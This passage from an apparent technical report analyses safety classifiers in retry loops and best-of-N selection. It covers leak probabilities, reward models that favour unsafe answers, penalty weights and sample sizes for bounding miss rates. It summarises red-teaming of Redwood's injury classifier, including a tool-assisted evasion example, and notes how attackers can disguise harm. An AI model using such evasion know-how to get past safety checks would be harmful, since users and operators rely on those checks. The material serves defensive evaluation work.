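A safety classifier's false rejections, which were absent from the tests, weaken the evidence from each rejection and favour a somewhat higher limit. On the other hand, the experiment treats a dangerous answer as at most eight times as bad as a missing one. An operator may consider it far worse than that, which would favour a lower limit.

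Methods that choose the number of samples by quality alone do not capture this trade-off. *BEACON* (2025) updates its estimate of the reward distribution after each sample and stops when another sample is no longer worth the compute. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each generation as paying to open a box with an unknown prize. Both methods keep the best completion so far, so another sample uses compute but cannot lower the best reward, whereas another draw in the safety loop can cause a leak.

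Iyengar takes the verifier's errors into account, choosing sample counts, models and thresholds from a small set of labelled examples. Across several allocation problems, the method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one. The forecasts did not have to be accurate in absolute terms, because an error that affects every option equally does not change their ranking. The method maximizes the chance of submitting a correct answer and counts a wrong answer the same as no answer, so an operator adapting it to safety would have to add a penalty for leaks.

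### Fixed limits, input classifiers and tightening thresholds

A fixed limit uses all the evidence that accept-or-reject verdicts can provide. Every request that reaches the third draw has had exactly two outputs rejected, so the number of rejections cannot distinguish one request from another. To do better, the system needs information about the prompt, or a different check on later draws.

An input classifier can supply the first kind of information. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a first stage that uses little compute flags about 5.5% of traffic for closer checking by a stronger classifier. A similar flag could set the draw limit. Suppose an input classifier flags 90% of attacked prompts and 5% of ordinary ones. If 1% of prompts are attacked, it flags 5.85% of traffic, and 15% of the flagged prompts are attacks. The stopping rule then gives K = 1 for flagged prompts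 and K = 3 for the rest.

Alternatively, the system can apply a stricter threshold after a rejection. Suppose the stricter threshold cuts b from 0.01 to 0.001 but raises r from 0.05 to 0.2. The rule then allows four draws in total if the system uses the stricter threshold from the second draw onwards, or five if it uses it from the start. The table compares these policies over a million requests, of which 10,000 are attacked, with C = 100 and c = 0.01.

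| Policy | Ordinary requests refused by the fallback | Unsafe completions delivered | Draws per request | Net value per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, K = 1 | 68,112 | 297 | 1.00 | 0.882 |
| Fixed, K = 2 | 4,686 | 408 | 1.08 | 0.934 |
| Fixed, K = 3 | 322 | 504 | 1.09 | 0.928 |
| Fixed, K = 10 | Almost none | 1,121 | 1.15 | 0.867 |
| Input classifier, K = 1 or 3 | 3,712 | 330 | 1.07 | 0.942 |
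| Stricter after the first rejection, K = 4 | 686 | 328 | 1.12 | 0.946 |
| Strict from the start, K = 5 | 465 | 74 | 1.31 | 0.969 |

Ten draws are worse than one in this example because the harm from the extra leaks outweighs the benefit of the extra answers. The input classifier gives fewer refusals and fewer leaks than K = 2.

The strict threshold works best when the system uses it from the start. If the system tightens the threshold only after a rejection, the first draw gets the looser check, and that draw causes most of the remaining leaks. Tightening later mainly saves draws on ordinary requests. With these error rates, it is better only when saving a draw is worth more than about 14% of the value of a safe answer.

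These gains depend on a stricter threshold actually separating safe from unsafe text better. The unsafe share of accepted outputs falls only if b falls by a larger factor than 1 − r. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as the threshold becomes very strict, accuracy approaches a ceiling set by the slope of the ROC curve at its origin, unless the classifier can accept some good outputs while accepting no bad ones. They also show that results at looser thresholds generally cannot predict where that ceiling lies. In one of their examples, two verifiers performed alike on a mathematics question at low compute and then diverged. An operator should therefore measure the strict setting directly. (Best-of-N raises its effective threshold in another way, by choosing from more candidates.)

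The value of an input classifier also depends on how much it can detect about a prompt before any draw. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of attempts among mathematics, programming and formal-proof problems. An extra attempt helps most on problems of intermediate difficulty, so an efficient system gives few or no attempts to problems that are hopeless at the available budget. A retry loop with a high limit instead uses the most draws on the prompts least likely to produce an output that passes the check.

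Bae found that prior information mattered more than the allocation policy. Using a related model's past results on the same problems raised the share of problems solved in the hardest set from 14% to 27%. Without such information, no policy tested did better than giving every unsolved problem an equal turn. Cheap predictors, such as features of the text or difficulty ratings from a language model, added at most 1.7 percentage points. The gain also nearly vanished when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers. Bae makes no claim about new user queries, but the results suggest testing whether an input classifier predicts the loop's outcome before using it to set K.

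### Harmless prompts that look suspicious

With a low limit, the system may refuse people who have done nothing wrong. Nurses, security researchers and novelists ask questions that resemble attacks, and the classifier may reject much more than 5% of good answers to these questions.

With K = 2, the fallback refuses only about 1 in 211 ordinary prompts. Per million requests, a third draw would deliver about 4,400 more safe answers to ordinary prompts and 96 more unsafe completions across all traffic. That is about 45 safe answers for each additional unsafe completion, which is worthwhile for an operator with C = 10 but not for one with C = 100.

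The objection is stronger for a harmless prompt on which the classifier rejects half of the safe answers. If s is still 0.98, the chance of reaching the fallback is 51% with one draw, 26% with two, 3.4% with five and 0.1% with ten. Retrying helps these users, but an input classifier may group them with attackers, and any increase in the limit then applies to both.

Suppose 1,000 flagged requests contain 850 of these harmless prompts and 150 attacked ones. Raising the limit from two to ten gives about 220 more harmless users a safe answer and delivers about 11 more unsafe completions. The change is worth making if the operator values preventing one unsafe completion at less than about 20 safe answers. With C = 100, the change is not worth making, even though a limit of two refuses a quarter of the harmless users.

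Reducing false rejections helps these users without giving attackers more draws. If a better classifier cut r on the harmless prompts from 0.5 to 0.2 without changing b, a system with a limit of two draws would refuse 4.7% of those prompts instead of 26%. Anthropic's published results suggest that large improvements are possible. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations. The 0.05% rate of Anthropic's later system comes from a different sample and measures something slightly different, but neither system relied on retries to keep refusals low. At a rate of 0.05%, retrying could recover at most 500 answers per million requests, and some of those requests would be attacks.

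When the classifier rejects nearly every safe answer to a harmless prompt, no reasonable limit on draws is high enough to reliably get one accepted. At a rejection rate of r = 0.95, ten draws still end in the fallback 60% of the time, and allowing more would mostly help attackers whose prompts look the same.

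## Choosing the best completion among those that pass

Unlike the retry loop, best-of-N with a safety veto uses a reward model to choose among the completions that pass:

1. Draw N completions from the base model, each from the original prompt.
2. Run the classifier on all of them and remove every one it rejects.
3. If none remains, deliver the fallback.
4. Otherwise, score the rest with the reward model and deliver the one with the highest score.

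The chance of reaching the fallback is (1 − a)^N, as in a loop with a draw limit of N. But the system generates all N completions even when the first would have passed. The output also no longer follows the base model's distribution conditioned on acceptance, because the ranking favours some accepted completions over others. The ranking may favour unsafe completions that the classifier missed.

The system can also rank all N completions first and run the classifier from the top down, delivering the first one that passes. The result is the same, and an ordinary request usually needs one check instead of ten when N is 10.

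### How the ranking changes the leak probability

The ranking affects safety only when at least one safe and one unsafe completion have passed. If an unsafe completion that passes always outscores the safe ones, the system leaks whenever at least one unsafe completion passes:

P(leak) = 1 − [1 − (1 − s)b]^N

If it always scores lower, the system leaks only when an unsafe completion passes and no safe one does. That is the chance that no safe completion passes, minus the chance that nothing passes:

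P(leak) = [1 − s(1 − r)]^N − (1 − a)^N

If the reward has nothing to do with safety, the leak probability is the same as for delivering the first accepted draw.

| Unsafe completions that pass | Ordinary prompt, N = 10 | Ordinary prompt, N = 100 | Attacked prompt, N = 10 | Attacked prompt, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always win the ranking | 0.20% | 1.98% | 9.5% | 63.0% |
| Rank no differently from safe ones | 0.02% | 0.02% | 9.1% | 43.8% |
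| Always lose the ranking | Almost zero | Almost zero | 8.7% | 24.4% |

On the ordinary prompt, about nine of the ten completions pass, and nearly all of them are safe. An unsafe completion that passes would be selected about one time in nine if the ranking were neutral. A reward model that scores unsafe completions above safe ones raises the leak probability ninefold, and one that scores them below safe ones removes almost all the risk.

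On the attacked prompt with N = 10, the ranking hardly matters, because both kinds of completion pass in only 0.8% of requests. Usually either no completion passes or only one does, so there is nothing to rank. With N = 100, there is more often a choice to make, so the ranking matters much more.

The reward model therefore has the most influence on ordinary requests, which make up most of the traffic. If 1% of requests are attacked and N = 10, a neutral ranking results in 1,121 leaks per million requests, mostly on attacked prompts. If unsafe completions always rank first, the total rises to about 2,900, and two-thirds of the leaks come from ordinary prompts.

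The earlier bound on the leak becomes N(1 − s)b and holds however the completions are ranked. For the ordinary prompt with N = 10, the bound is 0.2%. The leak from a retry loop is far below this, but the leak is almost as high as the bound if a reward model that scores unsafe answers higher chooses the completion.

### Why a reward model may prefer a harmful answer

A reward model trained to recognise helpfulness tends to score refusals low and detailed answers high, even if the details are dangerous. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) had a human expert judge 80 answers selected by a best-of-10 procedure. The base model had been trained with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that balances helpfulness against harm. The expert considered 76 answers helpful, but 32 of those were unsafe. The selection score already included a penalty for harm, so a score for helpfulness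 alone might have done worse.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) filters candidates with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, and ranks those that pass with a separate reward model. A third model, the HarmBench classifier, labels the winner safe or unsafe. An unsafe answer can win because no safe candidate passed the filter, or because it outscored the safe ones that did. As N, the number of candidates, grew, the first case became rarer, but the second became common enough that unsafe selections increased overall. With ShieldGemma as the filter, the pattern was the same but the overall increase was smaller.

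Some of these "unsafe" winners may be harmless answers that the HarmBench classifier mislabelled. Still, the two cases move in opposite directions, as the formulas predict once N is large enough for safe completions to pass regularly, which can take many draws. On the attacked prompt, the chance that only unsafe completions pass rises to 26% at an N of about 72, then falls.

An unsafe answer can get the highest score even if the reward model does not prefer unsafe answers on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest scores of correct and incorrect answers. When scores follow normal distributions, a large spread in the incorrect answers' scores can make results worse as N grows.

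The same can happen with safety. Suppose that equal numbers of safe and unsafe completions pass. The safe ones have an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the unsafe ones have an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. Although unsafe completions typically score lower, 2.3% of them score above 3, compared with 0.13% of the safe ones, so unsafe completions outnumber safe ones by 17 to 1 in that range. Drawing more candidates makes the highest-scoring one more likely to fall there.

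### A threshold that rises with N

The risk of choosing a bad answer is greatest when the same score both filters the answers and ranks them, because an error large enough to get a bad answer past the threshold also raises its rank. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) studies this design and proposes raising the threshold as the number of samples, N, increases.

Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses, labelled to show which one a person preferred. These labels don't show whether either response was acceptable, so the model learns to rank responses but has no natural pass mark. Rho and Lee address this by adding an "outside option" that lets the labeller reject every response. They then train the model so that a score of zero means a labeller would be equally likely to choose the response or reject it.

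A false acceptance occurs when the top-scoring response scores above zero but is actually unacceptable. Rho and Lee argue that this becomes more likely as N grows on hard prompts, where acceptable responses are rare:

1. Fix the number of acceptable responses among the candidates and add one more unacceptable response.
2. If an unacceptable response was already winning with a score above zero, the newcomer either leaves it in place or replaces it with another unacceptable response that scores even higher.
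3. If an acceptable response was winning, or nothing had passed, the newcomer may take first place by mistake.
4. The extra response can therefore create a false acceptance but never remove one.
5. On a hard prompt, nearly every extra draw is unacceptable, so the chance of a false acceptance rises with N.

The argument holds only if acceptable responses stay rare among the candidates. With enough samples, some will appear, and a good ranking may choose them.

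Rho and Lee tested this on film reviews. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, to continue the openings of reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the ground truth, and positive continuations counted as acceptable. The researchers simulated the labellers by adding random noise to the classifier's scores.

As N rose from 1 to 32, false acceptances rose from 104 to 210, even though the average true quality of the selected reviews improved. The paper reports 1,000 test prompts, but its detailed counts add up to 2,000, so the false acceptance rate at N = 32 was probably about 10%. When the best-scoring of 32 reviews was unacceptable, it passed 54% of the time.

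The remedy is to choose a threshold τ that keeps the chance of passing on a hard prompt the same for N draws as for one. Let F(x) be the share of responses to hard prompts that score x or less. All N responses score at or below τ with probability F(τ)^N, so the rule is

F(τ)^N = F(0)

If 90% of responses to hard prompts score below a threshold of zero, a single draw passes 10% of the time. With N = 32 draws, the threshold must exclude 99.67% of single responses to keep the chance that at least one passes at 10%. In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 at N = 4 to 0.75 at N = 32.

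To find hard prompts, Rho and Lee generated 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and tested whether fewer than 5% of a prompt's responses were likely to score above zero. With their settings, a prompt counted as hard if at most one of its 150 responses scored above zero.

The system then drew up to 32 reviews in two batches of 16. After each batch, it compared the best review so far with the threshold set for that number of reviews, and stopped if the review passed. False acceptances fell from 210 to 63. The drop came from the threshold, since the same two batches with a fixed threshold of zero produced 225 false acceptances.

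The stricter threshold also reduced recall, the share of acceptable winners that passed, from 95.4% to 65.7%. The system delivered 486 fewer acceptable reviews and 147 fewer unacceptable ones, or about 3.3 good reviews lost for each bad one avoided. An operator willing to give up 100 safe answers to prevent one leak would accept that tradeoff, but a review-writing service might not.

The experiment supports the argument about hard prompts, but its numbers are weak evidence about safety classifiers because the task was simple and nobody was trying to fool the check. A system that uses separate models for the veto and the ranking may also behave better, since the two models won't necessarily make mistakes on the same completions.

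### Checking fewer completions than the system draws

Raising the threshold is one way to stop the leak probability from growing with N. Another is to rank all N completions and run the classifier on only the top one or two. If those fail, the system delivers the fallback.

If the reward is unrelated to safety and to the classifier's verdicts, checking only the top one or two completions gives the same leak and refusal rates as a retry loop with a limit of one or two. On the attacked prompt with N = 10, the leak rate falls from 9.1% to about 1% or 2%, but more ordinary requests end in the fallback.

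Even if the reward model always ranks unsafe completions above safe ones, checking only the top-ranked completion keeps the leak on the attacked prompt at about 1%. The benefit is smaller on the ordinary prompt. At least one of ten draws is unsafe 18% of the time, and the classifier misses 1% of the unsafe completions that rank first, so the leak is 0.18%, almost as high as with ten checks. The system would also refuse many more ordinary requests.

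Limiting the number of checks relies on the reward model not giving higher scores to the unsafe completions that the classifier misses. A fluent, indirect answer that hides its harmful content might score highly and also pass the classifier. In the worst case, drawing ten completions and checking one can let an unsafe completion through as often as drawing ten and checking all of them.

### Subtracting a penalty instead of applying a veto

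Some systems use no veto and instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. A cost model estimates how harmful each completion is, and a weight λ determines how much harm counts against helpfulness. Pandit and colleagues penalise only the part of the cost c that exceeds a threshold d, choosing the completion with the highest value of

r(y) − λ max(c(y) − d, 0)

Here r(y) is the reward for completion y, not the false rejection rate. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, penalise the whole cost:

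r(y) − λc(y)

Three hypothetical candidates show how the methods can disagree. Costs run from 0 to 1, and the veto removes anything above 0.5.

| Candidate | Reward | Cost | Whole cost, λ = 5 | Whole cost, λ = 20 | Excess cost, λ = 10 | Excess cost, λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful answer | 4 | 0.40 | 2 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Detailed harmful answer | 9 | 0.70 | 5.5 | −5 | 7 | 3 |
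| Chosen | | | Harmful answer | Refusal | Harmful answer | Careful answer |

The veto removes the harmful answer and selects the careful one. With a penalty on the whole cost, no weight λ selects the careful answer, because it beats the refusal only if λ is below 8.6 and beats the harmful answer only if λ is above 16.7. A penalty on the excess cost selects the careful answer, but only if λ is above 25.

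If all the candidates resembled the harmful answer, the veto would return the fallback, whereas either penalty would still return one of them, however large its weight. On the attacked prompt, all ten draws are unsafe 90% of the time, so a system that relies on a penalty alone would leak on at least 90% of those requests, compared with about 9% for a veto.

### What the penalty can guarantee

Pandit and colleagues prove a guarantee for best-of-N, assuming that at least one candidate has a cost of d or less. If no reward exceeds R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the chosen completion has a cost of at most d + ε.

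In the proof, a candidate with a cost above d + ε scores less than R_max − λε, which is at most zero. The safe candidate has no penalty, so its score is its reward, which the proof assumes is at least zero. The safe candidate therefore always scores higher. Elsewhere the paper allows rewards as low as −R_max, and the proof would then need λ to be twice as large.

A veto gives the same protection with ε = 0 and doesn't require choosing a weight. Both methods depend on the cost model, because a harmful completion with a low estimated cost receives no penalty and passes the veto. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that sampling more candidates is certain to produce the best choice only if the reward and cost models are accurate.

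The accuracy of their cost model varied across their own tests. One version missed 8 of 534 unsafe responses and flagged 22 of 466 safe ones, rates close to b and r in the running examples. In another test, the cost model marked 898 answers from their newly trained language model as safe, and human reviewers judged 56 of those (6.2%) unsafe.

With best-of-10, the new language model gave safe answers to 76 of 80 prompts (95%), compared with 49 (61%) for the Safe RLHF model. Most of that difference probably comes from training. On a separate sample of prompts with one answer each, 93.6% of the new model's answers were safe, compared with 64.0% for Safe RLHF. These rates are close to the best-of-10 rates, so there is little sign that choosing among ten candidates made either model safer.

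### Choosing the weight to meet an average limit

A weight that is too low allows harmful answers, and one that is too high favours refusals. Chittepu and colleagues replace trial and error with a method called LARA, which sets λ so that the average cost meets a limit the operator has chosen:

1. Sample several completions for each of a set of calibration prompts, and compute their rewards and costs.
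2. For a trial value of λ, give more weight to completions with a higher r(y) − λc(y), and compute the weighted average cost.
3. If the average is above the limit, increase λ, and if it is below, decrease it.
4. Repeat until the average meets the limit, then use that λ to rank candidates in live use.

The search works because the average cost never rises as λ increases. For Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave a weight of 0.6. Chittepu and colleagues compared this with weights of 0 and 2.0 on 1,024 test prompts, using separate reward and cost models as evaluators. With a weight of 0, best-of-N produced highly harmful answers. Compared with 0.6, a weight of 2.0 made the answers less helpful and only slightly safer.

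When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, the weight made little difference to helpfulness or harmlessness. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge barely distinguishing between the two qualities. Its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the evaluation models, and the researchers recommend relying on the latter. That explanation is plausible, but the evaluation models come from the same research project as the data behind LARA's reward and cost models, so they may share some of the same errors.

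An average limit permits individual failures, which is the larger problem for safety. Suppose harm is scored from 0 to 1 and the operator sets an average limit of 0.02. If 1% of requests are attacks, a system could give a fully harmful answer to every attack and still meet the limit, as long as its other answers averaged 0.01. The limit also holds only for traffic that resembles the calibration prompts. As a precaution, the researchers suggest repeating the calibration on resampled prompts and using one of the higher resulting weights.

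A veto doesn't distinguish between passing completions with costs of 0.05 and 0.49, and the reward model may score the riskier one higher. To help correct this, an operator can apply the veto first and then rank the remaining completions by reward minus a penalty. If the classifier's misses tend to have higher costs than the safe completions, this moves the system towards the bottom row of the leak table, where unsafe completions lose, and almost eliminates leaks on ordinary prompts. The penalty helps little when the misses have very low costs, as they may when an attacker has found a way to disguise the harm.

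### How many candidates to rank

Drawing more candidates improves the best reward score quickly at first and then more slowly. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. On the ordinary prompt, going from 10 to 100 candidates also raises the worst-case leak from 0.2% to 2%.

Suppose, as for the draw limit, that a leak is 100 times as bad as a safe answer is good, and that the compute for each draw takes away 0.01 of a safe answer's value. If unsafe completions always rank highest, moving from first-accepted sampling to best-of-10 can reduce the expected value of an ordinary request by about 0.27 of a safe answer's value. Two-thirds of that loss comes from the added leak risk and the rest from compute. The ranking would have to improve the average answer by more than a quarter to justify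 the change. With a neutral ranking, only the compute loss of 0.09 remains.

A higher reward score is weak evidence of better quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common finding that true performance first rises with the number of candidates and then falls, as selection increasingly favours completions that the reward model overrates. Averaging several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, and few organisations train more than one for the same purpose. The paper proposes a pessimistic correction that leaves the reward model unchanged.

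Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more favourable to best-of-N. They measure success by win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the selected response to an ordinary one from the base model. If the reward model usually ranks two typical responses the same way as the judge, best-of-N is optimal by this measure, provided N is well chosen. Too large an N still worsens performance, so they propose a variant that penalises responses the base model would rarely write. They prove that this variant's performance does not decline as N grows.

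These results do not ensure safety, because a reward model that agrees with the judge on typical pairs may still favor unsafe completions. On the ordinary prompt, only about 1 pair of draws in 2,500 contains an unsafe completion that passes the check. A reward model could score the unsafe completion higher in every such pair and still agree with the judge on more than 99.9% of pairs.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, choose N using records of real outcomes instead of reward scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found that the selected completion's reward score kept rising with N, while accuracy could peak and then fall.

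Their method can use logs of single answers to estimate how best-of-N would perform. If a logged answer outscores a share F of the base model's draws, best-of-N is NF^(N−1) times as likely as a single draw to return it, and the method weights the answer's outcome by that ratio. For N = 10, an answer that outscores 99% of draws gets a weight of 9.1, while a median answer gets 0.02. The researchers estimate F by drawing extra samples, which need no outcome labels, and use a model's predictions of the outcomes to reduce noise in the estimate.

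The system chooses the candidate number of draws, N, with the highest cautious lower estimate of improvement over a single draw. If no estimate is above zero, it uses N = 1. With enough data, this rule has a high probability of doing no worse than a single draw on average. In a test with Qwen3.5-4B and a weak reward model, it chose a harmful N less often than a rule that took the highest estimate without allowing for uncertainty. Always using N = 256 did much worse than either rule.

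An operator could adapt the method to a safety veto by ranking every rejected completion below every accepted one and recording a refusal if the top-ranked completion was rejected. The outcome would also need a large penalty for leaks, meaning unsafe completions that pass, so that small gains in quality don't outweigh these rare failures. Estimating this outcome would take a lot of labelled data, because about 1 in 5,000 single draws on ordinary prompts is a leak, and 50,000 labelled answers would contain only about ten. Large values of N make the estimate even less certain, because a few high-scoring answers then get most of the weight.

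Instead of using a smaller N, a system can select less strictly by score. Soft best-of-N picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × score). A very large β almost always picks the top-scoring candidate, while β = 0 gives every candidate the same chance. If only candidates that pass the safety check are included, β = 0 has the same output distribution as returning the first candidate that passes. Intermediate values therefore give up some of the ranking's benefit to reduce the effect of its mistakes.

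*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft selection on models that control robots, with 75 candidates and a combined score for safety and task success. When the robot responded less strongly than assumed in the scoring, soft selection cut safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2% and raised safe task completions from 48.7% to 53.0%. Gains were similar when the robot responded too strongly, but the best β depended on the type of error and on which of these two results mattered more. Soft selection gives every candidate some chance of being chosen, including unsafe ones, so a language-model system should first remove the completions that fail the safety check.

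## Setting the threshold and measuring the classifier's errors

A system's safety depends on b and r, whether it delivers the first completion that passes or ranks several. The operator controls b and r through the classifier's threshold. If the classifier rejects every completion with a harm score above the threshold, lowering the threshold reduces b but raises r.

### Why retries make a strict threshold affordable

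A false rejection always ends in a refusal if the filter allows only one draw, but a retry loop usually draws again, and the new output will probably pass. The table compares three hypothetical thresholds on the example prompts.

| Threshold | r | b | Ordinary requests refused, K = 1 | Ordinary requests refused, K = 10 | Draws per ordinary request, K = 10 | Leak on the attacked prompt, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
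| As in the running examples | 0.05 | 0.01 | 6.9% | Almost none | 1.07 | 9.1% |
| Strict | 0.25 | 0.001 | 26.5% | 2 in a million | 1.36 | 0.95% |
| Very strict | 0.5 | 0.0003 | 51% | 0.12% | 2.04 | 0.29% |

Moving from the first threshold to the strict one takes 27% more draws on the ordinary prompt and cuts the leak on the attacked prompt by a factor of nearly ten. Without retries, the strict threshold would refuse about one ordinary request in four. It needs a somewhat higher draw limit because it would still refuse 7% of ordinary requests with K = 2, compared with about 0.13% with K = 5.

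These figures assume that the classifier rejects a quarter of the safe answers to each prompt. An average r of 0.25 could also mean that it rejects every safe answer to a quarter of the prompts and none to the rest, in which case retrying would not help. An operator can tell the two cases apart by sampling several completions per prompt for a set of ordinary prompts and checking whether the rejections are concentrated on certain prompts.

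Common rules for choosing a threshold don't account for retries. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of guardrail classifiers, uses the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In this report's notation that sum is (1 − b) + (1 − r), so the rule minimises b + r. It would pick the first row of the table because it weights a percentage point of false rejections the same as a percentage point of missed harm. In a retry loop, a false rejection mostly just uses extra compute, while a missed harmful output can reach a user. A more suitable rule is to decide how many extra draws and refusals ordinary users can tolerate, then take the strictest threshold that stays within those limits.

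A system can also use two thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade in which a small probe classifies the clear cases and a slower language model classifies the completions whose probe scores fall between the thresholds. Widening the gap between the thresholds sends more completions to the slower model and increases the average compute per draw.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

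Redwood Research's 2022 study, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, is the fullest early test of a strict threshold in a retry loop. A 2.7-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on fan fiction, was given three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. The completion counted as unsafe if it introduced a new injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death also counted. A 304-million-parameter classifier scored each snippet (the prompt plus the completion), and the loop stopped after 100 attempts if none passed.

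The researchers chose the threshold by its effect on quality. Contractors compared pairs of unfiltered completions and said which was better. The researchers used these comparisons to calculate how often contractors would have preferred a filtered model's text at each threshold, counting any prompt with no accepted completion as a loss. They chose the strictest threshold at which they could be 95% confident that contractors would prefer the filtered text at least 48% of the time, where 50% means equal quality.

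The resulting thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so the loop discarded any completion that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. Of 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 described an injury. The final classifier missed two of these and rejected 24.5% of the harmless snippets. In a direct comparison on 5,000 prompts, raters preferred the filtered completion 49.4% of the time, with a margin of error of 0.7 points.

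Neither of the two misses described an injury outright. In one, a character tells another, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", which might refer to a wound, an illness or a hangover.

Rejection sampling suits fiction because almost any scene can continue harmlessly in many ways. The researchers attribute much of the method's reliability to this and say that others need to test whether it is also reliable for open-ended generation. A nurse's question about overdoses, for example, has few good answers, and a classifier this strict might reject them all.

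The classifiers rejected about 25% of random snippets but 50 to 60% of the completions proposed during rejection sampling. The second figure is higher because the loop draws more completions for prompts on which most completions fail. Rejecting 50 to 60% means an average of 2 to 2.5 draws per accepted completion, compared with 1.33 at 25%. On a few prompts, all 100 attempts failed, including one for a scene in which sharp-toothed creatures turn on a group of soldiers.

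### What adversarial training changed

Redwood's researchers trained the classifier on attacks in three rounds. Contractors first wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored as harmless. GPT-3 then paraphrased those snippets to produce more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

To measure the effect, the researchers timed new attacks on the classifiers at their strict thresholds. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a miss in the classifier trained without attacks, and 26 minutes in the one trained on attacks from all three rounds. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. The 44-minute average is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 31 to 67 minutes.

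The training made no visible difference on ordinary snippets, where all four classifiers in the comparison missed two or three of the 2,447. It also did not remove the worst failures. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), a later post by lead author Daniel Ziegler under his username, describes a completion in which a character's eyes explode and he "died instantly". It scored 0.10%, below all of the thresholds. A colleague took about 40 minutes to construct it with the tool.

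Ziegler also reports that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although contractors had labelled most of them injurious. He suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize signs of that particular attack. He calls the tone of the team's first announcement "too positive".

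In the comments, one reader showed that GPT-3 could spot the death when prompted to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the example came from an attack on a different model. The important question is how quickly the same tool would find a failure in the new classifier.

The contractors had an advantage over most attackers because they wrote the completion themselves. Someone attacking a deployed loop writes only the prompt and must get the base model to produce a completion that the classifier misses. But half an hour is little work for a prompt that an attacker can keep reusing.

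### How many examples it takes to bound the false pass rate

Two misses in 2,447 give an estimate for b of 0.08%, but a classifier with a much higher rate could have done as well by luck. The Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation for proportions, finds the highest value of b that is still compatible with the result. For m misses among n unsafe examples, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the b that solves

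Σ C(n, i) bⁱ (1 − b)^(n−i) = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to m

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples from n. The left-hand side is the chance of m or fewer misses. For two misses in 2,447, the limit is 0.26%, about three times the estimate. For three misses, it is 0.32%. The test therefore cannot show which of Redwood's classifiers was best.

When there are no misses, the equation simplifies to (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05, and the limit is close to 3/n. An operator who wants to claim a false pass rate of at most 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 unsafe examples with no misses, and each miss raises the number of examples needed.

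| Misses found | Unsafe examples needed for b ≤ 1% | For b ≤ 0.1% | For b ≤ 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

Only unsafe examples count towards these totals, and they can be scarce. Redwood had to label all 100,033 snippets to find its 2,447 unsafe ones. On the ordinary prompt, where 2% of draws are unsafe, collecting 3,000 unsafe completions would require labelling about 150,000.

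Many tests are far smaller. *Beyond Red-Teaming* evaluates its classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records. Besides the Youden index, it uses a rule that sets the threshold so that no harmful example in the observed data passes, and it describes the result as a "zero-miss safety guarantee" on those data. Even if a classifier missed none of 100 new harmful examples, b could still be 3%.

The calculation also requires the operator to fix the threshold before looking at the test results. An operator who tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the fewest misses has partly selected for luck. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) tests detectors of hidden marks in generated text. One detector raised 4 false alarms on 5,000 unmarked texts, which gives an interval of 0.022% to 0.205% for its false alarm rate. Results on those same texts had guided the choice of configuration, so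 the paper calls its intervals descriptive and claims no guarantee from them.

Completions of the same prompt cause another problem, because they tend to pass or fail together. If a test has m completions per prompt and the misses on one prompt have a correlation of ρ, then n completions carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Suppose an operator draws 100 completions from each of 30 attacked prompts, and ρ is 0.1. The 3,000 completions are then worth about 275, and a result without misses supports a limit of 1.1% instead of 0.1%. More prompts with fewer completions each would make a better test.

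The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data, can account for such clusters but fails when there are no misses. Every resample then has no misses either, so the interval runs from zero to zero. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity screening, reports such an interval for a model that refused none of the toxin sequences it received. Redwood's researchers warn that their own bootstrap intervals are probably too narrow, because they found so few misses that they may have overlooked a rare but important one.

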